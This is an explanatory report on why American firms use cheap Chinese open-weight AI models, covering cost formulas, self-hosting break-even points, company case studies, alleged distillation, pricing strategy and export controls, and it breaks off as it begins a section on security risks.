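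The cost of checking the model's work matters most in this example. With these success rates, Kimi is cheaper if a check costs less than about $7, or five minutes of the programmer's time, and Astra is cheaper above that. A cheap model may therefore save money for a company with good automated tests but lose money on the same tasks for a company that relies on human review.

The formula probably understates the cost of using the weaker model, because it assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. A model that misdiagnosed a fault once may well do so again, and then a programmer has to fix the fault by hand.

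### When does it pay to run the model yourself?

A firm that runs a model itself has to pay for hardware and staff whether or not anyone sends a request. Large models need a lot of hardware even if they use only a small share of their weights for each token. According to DeepSeek (2026), its V4.1 Flash has 552 billion weights but uses only 8 billion to process an input token and 16 billion to produce an output token. The host still has to keep all 552 billion in memory. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is even larger. Moonshot stores most of its weights in a compact four-bit format, according to SemiAnalysis, but the 1.56-terabyte file still would not fit in the memory of a server with eight 141-gigabyte GPUs.

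GLM-5.3 and V4.1 Flash would fit. Assume that such a server rents for $3 per GPU per hour, or $17,520 a month, and that looking after it takes half the time of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, another $8,333. The firm then pays $25,853 a month before it has summarised a single complaint. It breaks even when a host would charge the same amount:

break-even volume = monthly cost of servers and staff ÷ host's price per task

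A host charges about 0.41 cents to summarise a complaint with GLM-5.3. At that price, running the model on rented GPUs for $25,853 a month would break even only if the retailer handled 6.3 million complaints a month, or 14.4 billion tokens, which is about 200 times its volume. If GPU rents halved, it would still need 4.1 million complaints a month to break even.

The server also needs enough capacity to handle the break-even volume. If it can process 15,000 tokens a second with GLM-5.3, that volume is 37% of its capacity over the month, a share called utilisation. Reaching 37% is harder than it sounds because customers write mostly during the day, so a server large enough for the busiest hour does very little at night. A commercial host can fill the quiet hours with requests from its other customers.

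It's doubtful that self-hosting DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash would ever save money. The hosted price is so low that the firm would need to process 54 million complaints a month to cover the cost of one server and half an engineer. One server couldn't handle that many, even if the model's use of fewer weights per token let it process 40,000 tokens a second. Adding servers helps only if each replaces more than $17,520 of hosted use, which means keeping it about 80% busy day and night.

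A small model such as Qwen3.8 27B can run on a single GPU, which costs $2,190 a month at the same rate. That is still about 150 times what the retailer would pay for DeepSeek's tokens, before counting staff. Self-hosting costs less for a firm that already owns suitable machines and has engineers with time to spare. For most other firms with the retailer's workload, keeping data in-house or controlling when the model changes is a better reason to self-host than saving money.

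### Do firms really save 60 to 90%?

Firms that move from closed to open-weight models are often promised savings of 60 to 90%. That is about right for the token bill on routine work, even between models of similar quality. Kimi K3.1 Pro's tokens cost 80% less than those of Astra, which has the same score in operations. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scores 49 in operations and 37 in engineering, close to the 47 and 38 of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The retailer's summaries would cost $14 a month in tokens with DeepSeek's model and $79 with Google's, a saving of 82%. The saving would grow to 91% in January, when Google's introductory price ends.

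*Is GLM-5.2 cheaper than the frontier?*, a June analysis by shayanspiel, also fits the claim. On a fixed workload of 20,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, GLM-5.2 cost 58% to 83% less than three closed alternatives. However, fixing the workload leaves out one of the main differences between the models, which is how many tokens each uses for the same task.

Once the comparison includes the tokens that models use on hard tasks, the saving against Astra falls to 41% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 20% for GLM-5.3. After adding the cost of checking and repair, the saving is about 50% on the retailer's summaries, but Kimi costs 14% more than Astra for its difficult programming. DeepSeek is no cheaper than Luna, the cheapest closed model in the table. The 60 to 90% figure therefore describes many invoices fairly but poorly predicts what a firm will save overall, especially if the firm never considered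 a cheaper closed model.

The size of the bill matters as well as the percentage saved. Paying 82% less than Google's price saves the retailer $64 a month, which would cover about two hours of an employee's time to test the new model. A company that spends $100,000 a month on agents would save $82,000 a month at the same rate, enough to employ several engineers to make the cheaper model work.

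## Why do some firms choose these models while others keep paying more?

A firm's size is a poor guide to whether it will switch to a cheaper model. Some startups with a few dozen employees have dropped closed models altogether, while some much larger software companies still use them. The House committees examined three companies that chose Chinese models, and the companies gave them more detail than firms usually make public.

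### Three companies that chose Chinese models

#### Airbnb

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied on Alibaba's Qwen models because they were fast and cheap, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* (2026). Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen for customer support. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another, which Airbnb fine-tuned, summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Both run on a service provider's computers in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb told the committees that it had paid Alibaba nothing.

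Airbnb summarises 7.5 million support cases a month, which is the retailer's task at 250 times the volume. If each summary also took 2,300 tokens, Airbnb would pay about $262,000 a month for GPT-6 Astra, $20,000 for Gemini 3.8 Flash or $3,600 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at late-2026 prices. Phone calls are probably longer than written complaints, so the real costs would be higher. Renting a server for GLM-5.3 would start to pay off at 6.3 million summaries a month, so Airbnb is one of the few firms that might save money by running a large model itself.

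#### DoorDash

DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that it had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families, meaning that it had spent at least $5,000 running each one. The total could be as little as $125,000, so the number of families is better evidence that DoorDash's engineers try many models than that the company depends on them. Like Airbnb, DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer.

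DoorDash's best-documented use of these models is in code review. In July 2026, its co-founder Andy Fang wrote that the company's AI code reviewer gave simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to Fortune (2026), he said using the Moonshot model was "better quality" at a "cheaper cost".

DoorDash tested this pairing against others on 105 past changes to its own code. In most of the systems, one model, the scout, reads a change and flags anything suspicious. A second model, the reviewer, checks the flags and drops those it finds to be wrong. Recall in the table is the share of known problems a system found, with serious problems counting for more.

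| Scout | Reviewer | Real problems found | Recall | Cost per code change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude Fable 5 | 537 | 65.2% | $3.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 504 | 53.6% | $3.91 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 396 | 45.8% | $2.35 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 164 | 30.7% | $0.75 |

Kimi and Fable together found the most problems, but they cost only ten cents less per change than the two Claude models they replaced. DoorDash changed both models at once and published no result for Fable with a Claude scout, so much of the improvement may have come from Fable.

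Comparing the two systems that used Opus 4.8 as the reviewer gives a fairer picture of what Kimi contributed. Replacing Claude Sonnet with Kimi as the scout cut the cost by 40%, but the system found 21% fewer real problems and raised 178 false alarms instead of 107. It did catch more of the 40 critical problems, 29 compared with 25. In effect, DoorDash used most of the savings from the Chinese scout to pay for a better American reviewer.

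#### Anysphere

Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, released its own coding model, Composer 2, on 19 March 2026. The announcement didn't mention that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat reports that within hours a developer intercepted traffic from their own copy of Cursor and found the base model's identifier in it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Cursor's executives then confirmed the origin, and that one of them said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing that went into the final model.

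Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company chose Kimi K2.5 as its base model. Cursor tested how well candidate models predicted its own code, how much they knew about programming and how well they kept track of a program's state, and also considered how efficiently each would run. It then trained Kimi K2.5 further, first on a large body of code and then by trial and error on programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions.

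Anysphere is the only one of the three whose money may have reached a Chinese developer. Willison (2026) reproduces a post in which Moonshot wrote that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, an American host, under "an authorized commercial partnership". Moonshot didn't say what Cursor or Fireworks paid.

### What firms want besides a low price

Some firms choose these models on price alone. Lindy, a San Francisco startup with just over two dozen employees, sells AI assistants that manage email and calendars. Its founder, Flo Crivello, told NPR that Anthropic had become the company's largest expense, ahead of payroll. Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek V4, which Crivello described as ten times cheaper. He says the switch saved the company millions of dollars.

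For Anysphere, being able to retrain the model mattered at least as much. If Cursor's figure is right, about three-quarters of the computing behind Composer 2 went into changing Kimi. A firm can change a closed model like this only through whatever training service the developer offers. Airbnb's fine-tuned summariser is a more modest example of retraining.

Other firms want to keep their data on machines they control. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that develops open models, told IT Brew that this is why heavily regulated firms such as banks and healthcare companies are among the most interested in open models. The House committees accept that running a Chinese model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China.

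Open weights also make a firm less dependent on its supplier. Rajeev Singh, who runs the work-management company Smartsheet, said that most software vendors are probably considering open models as a hedge against price changes in closed ones. Fitz Nowlan of SmartBear, which makes tools for software developers, said that an AI laboratory might launch a product that competes with its own customer's. Anysphere already faces such competition from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent called Claude Code.

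An American open-weight model would serve all these purposes too. Firms choose Chinese ones largely because they are better. In the most recent independent ranking reviewed by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026), the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. In a July letter to DoorDash, the committees acknowledged that firms may have sound business reasons for using them, including capability, cost, customisation and less reliance on a few closed suppliers.

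### When Anthropic's newest models went offline

On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer. It began restoring access on 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

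An American firm that had built a product on Fable therefore lost the model for nineteen days, although neither the firm nor Anthropic had chosen this. A firm running its own copy of Kimi would not have been affected. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 while the two models were offline. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-testing company Arena, said that restricting an American model "can immediately create an opening for a Chinese competitor" (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Meet the American techies who don’t care*).

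There is little evidence that firms took that opportunity. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers had an alternative. American companies on OpenRouter had already been sending more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week since February, four months before the order. On 6 July, less than a week after Fable came back, DoorDash announced that it was using the model for its hardest code reviews.

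The interruption is a good reason to have a second model ready, but less clearly a reason to choose a Chinese one. Anthropic's customers lost access because of a US government decision, and the government could also act against Chinese models. Nobody can remotely disable a downloaded copy of Kimi, but a ban could still force an American company to stop using it. The retailer in Lyon has a stronger reason to choose a Chinese model, because the June order was aimed at foreign users like it and an American ban on Chinese models might not apply to it.

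### Why did closed models keep 80% of the work?

Firms use open models less than the models' apparent benefits would suggest. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) tried to measure how much firms were giving up as a result. They collected daily prices and token counts for models on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. They added test scores from Artificial Analysis and from LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models.

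That summer, open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, 87% less than the $1.86 average for closed models. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. They were also catching up faster, taking an average of 13 weeks to match the best closed GPQA score in the first half of 2025, compared with 27 weeks a year earlier. Yet closed models still accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue.

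To check whether price and quality could explain this, Nagle and Yue estimated an equation for each model's use in July 2025:

log(tokens) = *a* × log(price) + *b* × test scores + *c* × open + error

If firms cared only about price and test scores, *c* would be close to zero. Nagle and Yue's estimates ranged from −1.0 to −2.1, so an open model was used 63% to 88% less than a closed model with the same price and scores. The estimate was no longer statistically significant when they allowed the effect of test scores to differ between open and closed models. The equation also doesn't show that openness itself put firms off, since open models may have had less familiar brands or worse tools.

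#### From dominated choices to $24.8 billion

Nagle and Yue call a closed model dominated if, in the same week, some open model had a higher test score and a lower price. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B scored 0.75 on GPQA, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4.1, and also beat it at coding. A billion input tokens cost $180 with Qwen and $2,000 with GPT-4.1, yet GPT-4.1 got far more use. Nagle and Yue count the $1,820 difference as a forgone saving for every billion tokens that went to GPT-4.1.

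They repeated this for every dominated model over 14 weeks. Choosing the best-scoring alternative each time would have cut total spending on OpenRouter by 57.4%, and choosing the cheapest would have cut it by 80.0%. Choosing the best value gave 70.6%, which they applied to the whole market:

70.6% × $35.1 billion = $24.8 billion a year

The market figure is less certain than the percentage. It starts from a Menlo Ventures estimate of $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025 and assumes exponential growth, with firms spending about three times as much in the second half. If spending had stayed level, the saving would have been about $12 billion. But Nagle and Yue's two other estimates of the market are higher and raise the saving to as much as $48.3 billion.

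Firms could also have saved some of this money by switching to cheaper closed models. Nagle and Yue estimated that if users of open models had switched to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, they would have paid only $0.35 billion to $1.23 billion more a year. The figure is low partly because few firms used open models, but also because some small closed models were already very cheap. Some firms were probably overpaying for a closed model that was old or larger than they needed, as the retailer would be if it used Astra for summaries that Luna could write well enough.

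#### What a test score leaves out

A higher score doesn't always make one model a good substitute for another. Nagle and Yue ran the comparison separately for each of four tests and averaged the results. An open model could therefore dominate a closed one on science questions and still be worse at the programming a firm used it for. They also compared prices per token, but models can use very different numbers of tokens for the same task.

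Cursor's researchers found that scores on public tests are often only loosely related to how useful a model is in practice. Some models have seen the answers during training, and the tasks tend to be small and unusually well explained. In two popular programming tests, the typical solution changes 7 to 10 lines of code. In Cursor's own test, drawn from its engineers' work, the typical solution changes 181 lines, and the instructions are much shorter. Cursor has an interest in promoting a test on which Composer 2 does well, but the difference in task size is hard to dispute.

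A firm can misread even an accurate score by treating "90% of the performance" as "90% of the value". In the retailer's programming example, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about 80% as high as Astra and cost 14% more once programmers had checked its work.

In Nagle and Yue's 2025 data, all open models together had about a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens. By November 2026, Chinese models alone had more than half. But in Menlo Ventures' wider estimate for American companies, open models reached only 19% of tokens in September 2026. Most firms still use closed models for most of their work.

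#### Do firms respond to price?

Nagle and Yue can't show how many firms would switch if open models became even cheaper, because the prices of most model families barely changed during their study. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian told IT Brew that use of open and Chinese models has jumped when a new Chinese model got a lot of publicity, as DeepSeek did in early 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. This suggests firms respond to news of a good alternative as well as to its price. Kimi K3 cost nearly as much per task as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, yet demand was so high that Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, switched to Kimi K3 for much of his daily work because it seemed "snappier" than Claude Fable.

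The savings also have to cover the cost of switching, which Eastwood points out in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* is missing from Nagle and Yue's $24.8 billion. Suppose the retailer needs 40 hours of a programmer's time, or $3,200, to test DeepSeek's model and adapt its software. Moving its summaries from Google's model would save it $64 a month, so it would need more than four years to recover the money, and it would surely have replaced the model by then. With 250 times the volume, Airbnb would save about $16,000 a month. Even if switching cost Airbnb fifty times as much as the retailer, it would recover the money in ten months. This helps explain why a small number of firms can account for so much of the use of Chinese models while most firms sensibly don't switch.

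### Firms that stay with closed models

Comment.io, a startup making a document editor for programmers and AI agents, turned down Chinese models because they weren't good enough. Its chief executive, Jon Gordner, told NPR that saving a few dollars wasn't worth it if his team then spent "two or three more weeks fixing its mistakes". Lindy's experience is consistent with this, since sorting email is easier than writing new software. Airbnb also uses Qwen for fairly routine work, and DoorDash kept an American model for the harder part of its code reviews.

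Smartsheet mostly uses models from Anthropic and Amazon, although Singh knows they cost more. He told IT Brew that the company currently cares more about getting products to customers quickly and will start to optimise for cost as volume grows. SmartBear made the same choice for a year and a half. Now that it knows which AI features its customers value, it is testing whether open-weight models could run them for less.

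The time it takes to test and set up a new model delayed a move at both companies more than any objection to Chinese models did. Frank Nagle gave Eastwood a similar explanation. Firms build a set of tools around a closed model and keep refining it, so moving is costly at first even if it saves money later. Some also wrongly believe that using an open model makes their data public.

Reputation matters more to companies that sell to security-conscious customers. Harman Kaur, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company Tanium, said Chinese open-weight models "tend to perform better", but she wasn't sure Tanium should offer them to its customers. Tanium is instead evaluating an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, an American startup. Other firms use Chinese models but avoid talking about it, as Anysphere did when it launched Composer 2. Concern about reputation may therefore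 reduce firms' disclosure of Chinese models more than their use of them.

Legal support is harder to assess. Nagle and Yue suggest that firms may prefer an established supplier that they can hold responsible if something goes wrong. None of these executives mentioned this reason, and a firm that wants a large American company backing the service can get several Chinese models through AWS, although AWS is unlikely to take responsibility for how DeepSeek trained its model.

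None of them mentioned sanctions either, though firms that worry about them may be less willing to talk to journalists. The Treasury Secretary had raised the possibility of sanctions or trade restrictions on Chinese firms that copy American models on a large scale, as the chairmen noted in their July letter to DoorDash. The investigation also makes Chinese models more expensive to use. Twenty-five days after Fang's post about Kimi, the chairmen asked DoorDash for seven categories of records, including risk assessments and internal messages, within two weeks. The letter wasn't a subpoena, but answering it would have taken lawyers and engineers a good deal of time. For a company with a small AI bill, that time could easily cost more than the model saves.

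Another reason Gordner stayed is that Comment.io doesn't pay list prices. It uses monthly subscriptions from Anthropic and OpenAI, which he believes both companies discount heavily to win customers. Nagle and Yue's data cover only pay-per-token use, so they overstate what a firm like his would save by switching. Gordner doubts the discounts will last, and he expects to start evaluating Chinese models when they end.

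## Why are the models so cheap, and will they stay cheap?

A developer pays to train a model once, before anyone uses it. Somebody then has to pay to serve the model, which means running it for customers, and that cost grows with every request. OpenAI needs to recover both costs from what it charges for GPT-6 Astra. A host that downloads a model under a permissive licence needs to recover only the cost of serving it:

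price of a closed model = serving cost + contribution to training + profit

price from an independent host = serving cost + profit

Every host of GLM-5.3 sells the same model, so customers have little reason to pay one host more than another. Competition therefore pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

### How much of the price can Chinese subsidies explain?

State-subsidised computers don't seem to be the only reason Chinese developers can charge so little, because Doubleword, an independent host outside China, can compete on price without Beijing's subsidies. It matches Zhipu's price for GLM-5.3 and undercut DeepSeek's for the July version of V4 Flash. Processing one of the furniture retailer's complaints with that version of V4 Flash would cost 0.023 cents with Doubleword and 0.064 cents with DeepSeek.

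Hosts of GLM-5.3 probably don't need to sell at a loss to attract customers. The eight-GPU server in the self-hosting example rents for $17,520 a month and could process 39 billion tokens a month if it were always busy, at a cost of $0.44 per million. Hosts charge an average of $1.79 per million for the retailer's mix of input and output, so they would cover the rent if the server were busy a quarter of the time. The margin on DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash is much thinner, since a host charging DeepSeek's price would have to keep the server busy about 80% of the time.

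Cheap electricity makes little difference to the cost of serving the models. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by as much as half. A server that draws 10 kilowatts uses about 7,300 kilowatt-hours a month. At 8 cents each, that is $584, or 3% of the rent, so halving the bill would cut the cost of serving by less than 2%. Chinese chips may need more power for the same work, but the saving would still be small compared with the price gap between GLM-5.3 and Astra.

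Subsidies therefore explain little of the price an American firm pays per token, though they may better explain why free models are available to download.

### Who pays for the training?

Chinese developers have kept training costs down partly through model design. Many of their large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many specialised parts. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* describes this design as a direct response to the US export controls that have limited China's access to advanced chips since October 2022.

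A common rule of thumb shows how much the design saves:

training computation ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Luong lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as having a trillion weights and being trained on 36 trillion tokens with about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. By this rule, it used only about 69 billion of its weights for each token. Using all of them would have taken 14 times as much computation. xAI's Grok 4, the largest American model in Luong's comparison, took 33 times as much computation as Qwen3-Max did.

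The Chinese state pays some of the remaining costs. Local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in open-source AI, and Beijing also subsidises customers' use of the models. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China say state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing allow the developers to sustain heavy losses. Stanford HAI also considers government support substantial, but says it is not the only reason for the models' success and is not guaranteed to continue.

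Private investors also fund companies that lose money, as American investors did with OpenAI. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its share price doubled on the first day. Giving models away may help a young company raise money, because a widely downloaded model makes the company known to investors, customers and potential employees.

Chinese developers also save money by building on each other's published work. American security agencies say Chinese developers have also taken a great deal from American developers without permission.

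### What did the September advisory allege?

The NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in an advisory on 8 September 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun had extracted billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies called this distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

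Distillation is a standard technique that developers often use to make smaller versions of their own models. The agencies objected to the scale of the copying and to how the companies got access. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a grey market of "transfer stations" that resell access to American models and hide who is using them. DeepSeek allegedly also prompted models to write out their reasoning step by step, although the models' developers restrict access to that reasoning. A model trained on it can learn how to solve a problem as well as what the answer is.

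Most of the evidence the agencies describe is patterns in accounts and traffic. Many accounts had similar registration and payment details, and some sent up to millions of queries on a single topic. MiniMax reportedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. According to Just Security, Anthropic had reported similar activity in February, attributing 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese laboratories. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, but so many linked accounts are hard to explain as ordinary use.

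These patterns are stronger evidence that the companies copied outputs than of how much the copying improved their models. SecureWorld lists GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3. But all three came out months after R1, so they can only have helped with later versions, such as the V3.2 that our retailer chose. Any copying that helped DeepSeek catch up in the first place must have been from earlier models, such as GPT-4.

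The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation. The figure also excludes the research before the final training run. But buying the data would not have added much, since ten billion output tokens would cost $500,000 even at Astra's $50 per million. DeepSeek would have saved far more by not having to fund the research behind the American models' answers. So $5.6 million could be roughly right as a computing bill and still badly understate the cost of developing such a model independently.

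The agencies' only statement on Beijing's role was that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly distinguishes awareness from state direction, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence of such direction in the advisory.

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the allegations had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to Sinocism's translation in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures, but it didn't address the alleged fake accounts. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

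The ministry is right that the copying goes both ways. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that Western laboratories use Chinese models as teachers and sources of training data, and gives Thinking Machines Lab as an example. But training on the outputs of a model published for others to use is different from opening fake accounts to get around a supplier's restrictions. The ministry argues that those restrictions, particularly the geographic ones, are unfair.

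If American developers stop the distillation, hosts can still run existing Chinese models just as cheaply, but future ones may cost more to develop or arrive later.

### Why give the weights away?

The House committees see a state strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. They cite the Chinese State Council's call for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". These statements are good evidence of what some officials and state researchers want, but weaker evidence of why Moonshot or DeepSeek releases a particular model.

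Lawfare describes one way the strategy could work. China gives away the weights to enter a market, then sells the more expensive components needed to run them, as it did with telecommunications. This could happen in a country that buys its data centres and cloud services from Chinese companies. It is less likely in Ohio, where the retailer can run DeepSeek's model on AWS and the money for those components goes to American companies.

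The developers also have commercial reasons to publish their weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) presents support for open weights as a deliberate response to China's shortage of computing power. Leading Chinese AI founders think this shortage has left the country about two years behind the United States. A company without enough chips to serve foreign customers can still reach them if AWS and other hosts supply the computers. In July, Moonshot was so short of computing power that it had to turn away new subscribers. Publishing the weights also makes it easier to win over American firms that would never send their data to China.

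Chinese developers face many rivals at home and, as Luong notes, customers who are unwilling to pay much for software. Luong cites Epoch AI's count of Chinese open models, which rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025. If Zhipu tried to charge for its weights, many customers could download Qwen or DeepSeek instead. A developer may therefore publish its weights because its competitors do, even if it doesn't expect to profit from them later.

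These motives can operate at once, and Kotasthane and colleagues treat several of them, along with the pursuit of prestige, as reinforcing each other. Luong leaves open whether China chose its approach for strategic reasons or adapted to necessity. Commercial pressure seems enough to explain most of the releases. But Beijing could use the resulting dependence even if it didn't plan it, so the most important question for the future is whether anyone could raise prices once firms rely on the models.

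### Could developers raise prices later?

Penetration pricing means selling cheaply at first to charge more once customers are tied in. Suppose a software company needs a model for two years, and serving it costs any supplier $60,000 a year. An American supplier charges $100,000 a year. Switching models would cost the company $50,000.

A Chinese supplier offers a closed service for $40,000 in the first year and loses $20,000. In the second year it can charge up to $150,000, because the company would have to pay that much to switch and use the American service:

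highest second-year price = rival's price + switching cost

The Chinese supplier makes a $70,000 profit over the two years. The company pays $190,000, only $10,000 less than if it had chosen the American supplier from the start.

Now suppose the Chinese supplier had published the weights. In the second year, the company can keep using the old model through another host for $60,000. To earn more than that, the supplier has to offer a better version, and the company will pay extra only for the improvement:

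highest second-year price = cost of running the old model + value of the improvement

The American service still sets an upper limit of $150,000.

| | First-year price | Highest second-year price | Supplier's two-year profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | $40,000 | $150,000 | $70,000 |
| Open weights, improvement worth $15,000 | $40,000 | $75,000 | −$5,000 |
| Open weights, improvement worth $90,000 | $40,000 | $150,000 | $70,000 |

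Keeping the old weights protects a customer well if the old model is still good enough. The retailer could probably summarise complaints with V3.2 for years. A company like Anysphere, whose customers compare its coding model with the newest ones, would fall behind much sooner and might have to pay almost as much as if it had no weights.

Moonshot already charges much more for its better models. In January 2026, a million tokens, in a mix of three input tokens to one output token, cost $1.20 with Kimi K2.5 and $4.81 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to Luong. At Moonshot's list prices, the same mix cost $6.00 with Kimi K3 in July and costs about $4.00 with K3.1 Pro. K3 is a much larger model, so some of the increase presumably covers computing costs. A firm satisfied with K2.5 can keep running it and avoid the increase.

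Competition also limits what developers can charge for improvements. DeepSeek cut its prices in September, and small American models are now cheap enough to limit what Chinese developers can charge. If K3.1 Pro's token price rose by a fifth, the retailer would pay less overall for its summaries with GPT-6 Luna. Penetration pricing would work much better if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights and raised their prices together. That is harder for competing companies to do unless the government makes them.

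### Is access narrowing?

Some licences have become stricter. The Decoder reports that Chinese licences had grown more generous up to 2025, but Kimi K3's licence requires large hosts to negotiate with Moonshot. The House committees see such licences as a sign that the developers have begun to profit from the dependence they created. Hosts could pass any fee on to their customers. But a developer that needs to pay for its next model would want the same terms even if it had no plan to make users dependent.

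Some developers also keep their best models closed. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing its weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba had also kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private in 2025, so this is not much of a change. Like Google, it gives away smaller models and sells access to its flagship.

The Chinese government could restrict access far more than any one company. In July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on overseas access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Nine days later, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to seize a "historic opportunity to encourage open-source", The Wire China reports. Cheung and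 Wang think Beijing is moving towards a tiered system in which developers could release basic models freely, the most advanced ones would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China.

On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* interprets the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open weights. The details are milder than that title suggests. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), most AI technologies would remain freely exportable, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, so they would not affect the retailer's copy of V3.2. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes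 outright bans, including one on the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data. Few foreign firms could have expected to download that technology.

However, the draft covers deploying models on servers abroad if they contain restricted technology, but exempts access through Chinese companies' own online services. If Beijing used these rules to hold back a future DeepSeek model, the retailer could still use it, but only by sending its customers' complaints to DeepSeek. It would also lose the protection against price rises that comes from having its own copy of the weights. The controls could therefore make American firms more dependent on Chinese suppliers without reducing their use of Chinese models.

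So far, Beijing has let the releases continue. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October a social media account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the ministry was still consulting on the draft. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that by early December the model led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, so Moonshot was not holding back its strongest work. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that observers have predicted a more closed Chinese system since R1, yet the releases have continued.

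The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it could cut off the supply, but isn't doing so. That seems about right, and the risk falls mainly on firms that need each new model. Routine work will probably stay cheap, because hosts can keep running the models they already have and Luna costs nearly as little. But a company that relies on the best Chinese coding model can't be sure of getting the next one at a similar price, or at all, because Moonshot could charge much more for it or Beijing could keep it off American servers.

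## What security risks come with the models, and which have been measured?

If the furniture retailer runs a DeepSeek model on its own servers, DeepSeek doesn't see its customers' complaints, but the retailer still depends on how DeepSeek trained the model. A hacker can also use the same model against a bank in Seoul that has never installed it. The retailer can avoid its own risk by choosing another model, but that doesn't protect the bank. People who argue for restricting Chinese models often cite both problems, but a rule about which models American firms may use can reduce only the risks that come from those firms' use.

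### Data reaching the developer

Sending data to DeepSeek's own online service is the best-documented risk and the easiest to avoid. If the retailer uses that service, it sends DeepSeek about 365,000 complaints a year, many with a name and address. DeepSeek stores its app users' data in China, where the law requires companies to assist state intelligence work.

A supplier can also expose data through carelessness. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported the problem. Any supplier can make such a mistake, but it can expose only the data it has received.

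If the retailer uses AWS or its own servers instead, the main remaining danger is the software around the model. Blocking every outgoing connection the software doesn't need prevents most leaks.

### Political censorship and slant

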